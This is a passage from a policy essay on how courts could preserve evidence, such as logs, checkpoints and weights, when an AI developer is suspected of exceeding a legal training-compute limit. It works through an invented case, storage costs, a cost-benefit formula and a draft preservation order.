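International courts have been cautious too. The ICJ's statute lets it ask a state for documents and take "formal note" of a refusal, but specifies no further consequence. In the *Corfu Channel* case, Britain withheld naval orders on grounds of secrecy, and the Court declined to draw any conclusion from the refusal that the events did not support. The UN's war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia was stricter. In *Blaškić* (1997), its appeal judges held that states could not withhold documents simply by invoking national security, though a judge could examine the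 most sensitive ones in private. The Security Council gave that tribunal powers the ICJ lacks, but states could write a similar rule into an AI treaty.

The treaty would also have to say what a tribunal may infer from a refusal. If the tribunal automatically presumed guilt, a state could accuse a rival of a breach just to make it choose between exposing a secret model and losing the case. Ray noticed the same problem in Texas, where X and xAI had left OpenAI to choose between handing over its code and admitting a disputed fact. A fairer rule would require the accuser to first produce some independent evidence, such as intelligence about a large training run. The tribunal could then offer the accused state a neutral expert or a test on the state's own machines. If the state rejected both, the tribunal could presume that the test would have gone against it, but only on the question the test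 was meant to answer.

Secrecy is a reason to refuse inspection of evidence, but not to delete it. In *Jewel v. NSA*, a lawsuit over mass surveillance, a federal court ordered the US government to preserve evidence while the government argued that the subject was too secret to litigate. The National Security Agency later admitted deleting some of the data anyway. The Air Force, by contrast, kept its accident report. The daughter of one of the men killed in the 1948 crash obtained a declassified copy in 2000 and found that it described maintenance failures but gave no details of the secret equipment. An appeal court refused to reopen the case in 2005, but by then anyone could read the report and judge the Air Force's claim.

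## What would an order for a suspected red-line breach say?

To see how the parts of an order might fit together, suppose a law forbids using more than 10²⁵ operations to train a single model. A developer trains a model with one trillion parameters (weights), about 60 billion of which are active for any one token. It reports that it started on 1 March with 5,000 chips and stopped on 20 March, well short of the limit. On 9 May, one of its engineers tells the regulator that the run continued until 29 April. The developer deletes each log after 30 days.

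*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports that each chip did 858 trillion useful operations per second on a model of about this size. At that speed, 5,000 chips would reach the limit in 27 days. They would reach about three quarters of the limit in the 20 days that the developer admits, and more than twice the limit in 60 days.

On 9 May the logs go back to 9 April, so they cover the last 21 days of the alleged run. If they show that all 5,000 chips were working on this model, the regulator can add those 21 days to the admitted 20, which puts the total about 50% over the limit. But the oldest day of logs is lost every day. By 23 May the logs would cover only seven days of the run, and adding those to the admitted 20 would bring the total almost exactly to the limit. If the court took 76 days, as the ICJ did in the Timor-Leste case, no logs of the run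 would be left.

### What it costs to keep everything

A trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes. A checkpoint is much bigger because it also holds a more precise copy of the weights and the optimizer's running totals. A common rule of thumb is 16 bytes per weight, which makes 16 terabytes per checkpoint and 3.2 petabytes for 200 checkpoints. At $0.02 per gigabyte per month, storage would cost about $40 a month for the weights alone and $64,000 a month for the 200 checkpoints.

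Sixteen bytes per parameter is probably too high, because it seems to include gradients, which the software recalculates at every step and doesn't need to save. *TierCheck* (2026) gives 14 bytes for a full snapshot, and *Supercharging Olmo-core* gives 12, which matches the measured size of a checkpoint from a 167-billion-parameter model. In *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), the infrastructure company Lablup measured checkpoints of 1,295 gigabytes for a 102-billion-parameter model, or nearly 13 bytes per parameter. The size also depends on the optimizer. The formula in *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) gives about 8 bytes for an optimizer called Muon and 12 for the more common AdamW. At 12 bytes per parameter, the 200 checkpoints take up 2.4 petabytes and cost $48,000 a month to store.

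The price assumption still holds, since Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* lists standard storage at about $0.02 per gigabyte per month, but it may not hold for long. *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that hard drives and solid-state drives have doubled in price, and *NetApp Raises Storage Prices, Keystone Rates By Up To 35 Percent* (Kovar, 2026) reports increases of up to 40% on one supplier's hard-drive systems.

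Archive storage is far cheaper, at about $0.0012 per gigabyte. Google Cloud bills for at least a year, but that year would still cost less than one month of standard storage. Reading ten checkpoints back for testing would add about $5,600. Moving all 200 out of Google's cloud would cost about $180,000, which is a good reason to leave most of them where they are.

In the invented case, the developer has already deleted all but 200 checkpoints. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes a one-trillion-parameter model whose developers saved a checkpoint every 48 minutes, which would produce 1,800 in 60 days.

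Storage costs depend on the kind of log. Lablup recorded how 504 chips and the machines around them were running, every 30 seconds for 55 days, producing only 126 gigabytes of records. Thirty days of similar records for 5,000 chips would take about 0.7 terabytes. Users' conversations can take much more space. A billion requests a day at ten kilobytes each would fill 300 terabytes in 30 days and cost $6,000 a month to store. The model in this case, however, has no users yet.

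| Evidence | Size | Standard storage, per month | Archive storage, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine records, 30 days | 0.7 TB | $14 | Under $1 |
| Final weights | 2 TB | $40 | $2 |
| 200 checkpoints | 2,400 TB | $48,000 | $2,700 |
| All 1,800 checkpoints, if they still existed | 21,600 TB | $432,000 | $24,000 |

### The smallest files may settle the case

Machine records are useful here because the dispute is about how long the chips were training. In Lablup's data, the chips were more than 99% busy during stable training, with a short dip about every two hours while the software saved a checkpoint. Lablup found 523 saves from bursts of writing to storage alone. An investigator could count the bursts the same way and ask what happened to any checkpoint missing from the developer's inventory.

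Scher and Thiergart describe a related method called compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did and shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden run. They warn that power use and similar measurements may not reveal what chips were doing if a state tries to hide it. The developer in this case could say that its chips spent April on a different model.

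The checkpoints could test that explanation. Each checkpoint in *Supercharging Olmo-core* contains the weights, counts of training steps and tokens, the run's settings and a list of its data. A standard estimate of the operations used in training is six times the active parameters times the tokens. A model with 60 billion active parameters would therefore reach the limit after about 28 trillion tokens, so a count of 60 trillion would be strong evidence against the explanation.

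The counters and settings take up less than 100 megabytes per checkpoint, and nobody can run them as a model. A court could therefore have them copied on the first day with almost no risk. But the developer could have edited a counter, so an expert would still need some full checkpoints to repeat parts of the training.

### Weighing the evidence against the risk

Preservation is justified when

*L* × *D* × *V* > *C* + *T* × *H*

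where

- *L* is the chance that the evidence would be lost without the order;
- *D* is the chance that it would decide the case;
- *V* is the value of a correct decision;
- *C* is the cost of storage and disruption;
- *T* is the added chance of theft;
- *H* is the harm a theft would do.

The numbers below cover one year and are invented, apart from the storage costs. In this example, a correct decision is worth $100 million, and any model files the developer keeps have a 1% chance of being stolen each year. An order to keep the files in place adds to that risk only if the developer would otherwise have deleted them. For the weights, the chance of that is 10%, so the order raises the chance of theft by 10% of 1%, or 0.1 percentage points.

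| | Machine records | Final weights | 200 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of loss (*L*) | 100% | 10% | 80% |
| Chance of deciding the case (*D*) | 30% | 20% | 40% |
| **Expected benefit** | **$30 million** | **$2 million** | **$32 million** |
| Storage and staff time (*C*) | $0.1 million | $0.1 million | $0.7 million |
| Added chance of theft (*T*) | 1% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Harm from theft (*H*) | $1 million | $1 billion | $1 billion |
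| **Expected cost** | **$0.1 million** | **$1.1 million** | **$8.7 million** |
| Result | Preserve | Preserve, narrowly | Preserve |

The risk of theft affects the result much more than the price of storage, which would have to rise about fortyfold before the checkpoints stopped being worth keeping. The weights would not be worth keeping if the yearly chance of theft were 2% instead of 1%, or if a theft did more than $1.9 billion of harm. For the checkpoints, the harm would have to exceed $3.9 billion. The machine records are worth keeping on any plausible numbers.

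The chance that the developer would delete the files matters less than one might expect, because a higher chance raises both sides of the formula. Leaving aside the small storage cost, the result depends on whether *D* × *V* exceeds the yearly chance of theft times *H*. Lawyers may therefore spend a lot of time on whether a developer can be trusted to keep its weights when they should be arguing about how secure the weights are.

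The table also treats each kind of evidence as if it were the only one. If the court keeps the machine records and the checkpoints, there is only a 42% chance that neither decides the case (70% × 60%), assuming they succeed or fail independently. The expected benefit of also keeping the weights then falls to about $0.8 million, which is less than the cost. If the court instead takes an encrypted copy with a one-in-2,000 chance of theft and lets the developer delete its own copy, the cost falls to $0.6 million and keeping the weights is worthwhile again.

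No judge could measure the value of a correct decision or the harm from a theft this precisely, so the formula is more useful for identifying which disagreements matter than for settling them.

### A draft order

The regulator takes the engineer's statement to a court on 9 May. The court's order might say:

1. **Grounds.** The regulator has given specific facts that provide reasonable grounds to suspect that the developer trained this model past the limit. It does not have to show that a breach is likely.
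2. **Evidence.** The developer must keep the following, starting with the most urgent: machine records and event logs since 1 March from every site it owns or rents; messages between the people who ran the training; the counters, settings and code; all remaining checkpoints; the final weights; and the training data.
3. **Within two hours,** the developer must switch off every process that could delete this evidence, including any AI agent with permission to delete files, and name a senior employee who is responsible for compliance.
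4. **Within 24 hours,** it must hash the files and give the court a confidential list of their hashes, sizes, dates and locations. It must not move or re-save any file before hashing it.
5. **Within three days,** it must give the custodian a copy of the machine records, event logs and counters. Within ten days, it must also deliver an encrypted copy of the final weights and the last checkpoint. Five holders will each have a share of the key, and any three can open the copy.
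6. **Inspection.** Nobody may open the copies without a further order. The court's expert may check that their hashes match the list.
7. **Business.** The developer may keep using the model and may train new versions from a separate copy. It may not publish the weights or send them outside its own systems, except to the custodian.
8. **Review.** The court will review the order after 30 days and then every 90 days. Each time, the regulator must explain what it has done with the evidence and why it still needs each item. The order continues until the court changes it.
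9. **Costs.** The developer pays for storage on its own systems, and the regulator pays the custodian. If the court finds no breach, the regulator refunds the developer's reasonable costs.
10. **Disobedience.** The court may impose a fine as large as the maximum for breaking the training limit. If the developer deletes a day's machine records after receiving this order, the court may presume that all 5,000 chips spent that day training the model, unless the developer proves otherwise.
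11. **End.** After the last appeal, the court will check whether another case needs the evidence. If none does, the custodian must return or destroy its copies within 30 days, the holders must destroy their shares of the key, and each must confirm this in writing. The court may keep the hashes.

The court can accept a fairly low level of suspicion because the order does not let anyone read the files. On the figures above, the machine records would be worth keeping even if they had only a one-in-800 chance of deciding the case. The court should require stronger evidence before it lets anyone inspect the files or stops the developer from using the model.

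The deadlines are short but realistic for a large developer. Lablup's storage system delivered about 150 gigabytes per second when a training run restarted. At that speed, a developer could read and hash 2.4 petabytes in about four and a half hours if enough processors shared the work. Hashing need not slow other training much, because Lablup's chips hardly used the storage network between saves.

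The order bans re-saving files because re-saving can change their hashes, which would make an honest developer look guilty of tampering. *Supercharging Olmo-core* explains that software can save the same checkpoint as a different set of files when the number or arrangement of chips changes.

The presumption about missing days is meant to make deletion pointless. Each missing day would count as another 3.7 × 10²³ operations, so a developer that deleted a week of records would add about a quarter of the limit to its total. It would be unfair to apply the presumption to records the developer deleted on its normal schedule before it received the order.

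### Fishing expeditions

A developer could object that the order is a fishing expedition, meaning that the regulator has only the word of one unhappy engineer and hopes to find the rest of its case in the developer's files. The objection has some force, because a regulator that can easily get such orders may start asking for them whenever a developer buys a lot of chips.

The draft partly addresses this by treating preservation separately from inspection. If the suspicion is wrong, the developer loses some staff time and a few months of storage fees, and it gets most of the money back. The machine records may also clear the developer by showing that the chips stopped running on 20 March.

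The court should still require the applicant to name the model, the dates and the rule, and to explain what each kind of evidence could prove. The engineer's statement would meet that requirement, but a request for "all records about AI training" would not.

The list of sites is the hardest part of the order to keep narrow. Scher and Thiergart point out that many small data centres can work together on one large training run, so an order limited to the main site might miss most of the computation. The draft covers every site, but requires only machine records and event logs from all of them. A rival can still learn from these records how many chips a developer has and how well it uses them, which is another reason to keep them closed until a judge has heard both sides.

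Repeated orders would be a bigger problem than a single mistaken one. Ten orders a year based on weak suspicions could leave a developer with ten sealed models, each of which a thief might steal. The reviews should therefore be strict, and a regulator that hasn't asked to test any checkpoint by the second review should normally lose the right to have most of the checkpoints kept.

### Developers who keep fewer records

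If developers learn that courts will freeze their logs, they may delete logs after seven days instead of 30. In the invented case, the logs on 9 May would then go back only to 2 May, three days after the run ended, and the engineer's warning would come too late to save the run's logs. Dehghantanha and Homayoun count logging practices that suppress useful traces as one way to frustrate an investigation.

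A developer can't stop making checkpoints and machine records, because it needs them to train the model. Lablup counted 23 training runs that ended abnormally, roughly one for every 56 hours of training, and a cluster with ten times as many chips would probably fail more often. Without checkpoints, the developer would have to start again after each failure, and it needs machine records to find the faulty chip. But it could delete both soon afterwards, keeping only the last checkpoint or two.

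Harsher penalties for disobeying orders would not stop a developer from deleting its records before it has any duty to keep them, because doing so violates no order. They might even give developers another reason to keep no records.

A better solution is to require a developer by law to keep the cheapest records, starting before anyone suspects a breach. A year of machine records for 5,000 chips would take up about 8 terabytes and cost $166 a month to store. The developer could also keep the counters and a hash from every checkpoint, even if it deleted the checkpoint. The counters and hashes from all 1,800 checkpoints would fill a small part of one ordinary drive.

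The law could also require the developer to keep a few full checkpoints, in consecutive pairs. An expert could repeat the 48 minutes of training between the two checkpoints in a pair using 4,000 chip-hours. If the developer kept only every ninth checkpoint, the expert would have to repeat more than seven hours of training, which would take 36,000 chip-hours. Keeping one randomly chosen pair a week would leave about 18 checkpoints from a 60-day run and cost around $4,300 a month.

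These rules would remove most of the advantage of deleting early. They would not cover messages between employees, which a cautious company could still delete after a week or never write. Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that record-keeping has to be "cheap, default, and practical enough to be used". The refund in the draft order helps a little, because a developer with nothing to hide would not pay for having kept good records.

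### Models that seem too dangerous to keep

Suppose the developer's own tests suggest that the model could help a small group cause a pandemic. The developer might argue that deleting every copy immediately is safest, and that a court order to keep one would put the public at risk for the sake of a lawsuit.

The formula supports this argument if the harm is large enough. If a theft would do $100 billion of damage, a 1% yearly chance of theft has an expected cost of $1 billion a year. That is ten times the assumed value of a correct decision, so it would exceed the benefit of keeping the weights even if they were certain to decide the case.

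Over one week, however, the same 1% yearly risk comes to about 0.02%, and the expected cost falls to $19 million. If the developer would otherwise certainly delete the weights, they are worth $20 million as evidence (20% × $100 million), slightly more than that cost. On these numbers, a court could justify keeping the model for a week of tests but not for a year of litigation, though better security would justify keeping it longer.

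A correct decision would probably also matter more for such a model. If a developer gave a model a dangerous ability by accident, governments need to know how it happened, because other developers may be close to doing the same. Deleting the weights would still leave the developer with its data, code and experience, and in this case it could train the model again in 60 days.

There is also an obvious conflict of interest. The developer is the suspect, and "we deleted it for safety" would be a convenient explanation for destroying evidence. The court should therefore not accept the developer's word about the danger. It could add a term like this to the order:

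> The developer may ask at any time for permission to destroy the model, and the court will hear the request within 24 hours. An independent expert must first confirm the danger, run any urgent tests that can be done safely, and record the hashes. The developer must then destroy every copy of the weights and every checkpoint from which someone could rebuild the dangerous ability. It must keep the logs, counters and test results.

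The developer should stop running the model while it waits for an answer. An encrypted file on a disconnected drive can't act by itself, so the main dangers during those hours are theft and a careless test. The custodian's copy would be quick to destroy, because three of the five holders could make it unreadable by erasing their shares and any backups.

Deleting the model need not end a case about the training limit, because the logs and counters could still show that the developer exceeded it. Deletion would do much more damage to a case about what the model could do. The week of tests would be the only chance to find that out, so both sides' experts should help choose the tests.

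In an emergency, such as a theft in progress, even 24 hours may be too long to wait. The order could let the developer delete the model first and explain afterwards, but the developer would have to prove that the emergency was real. If it couldn't, the court should treat the deletion like any other breach of the order.
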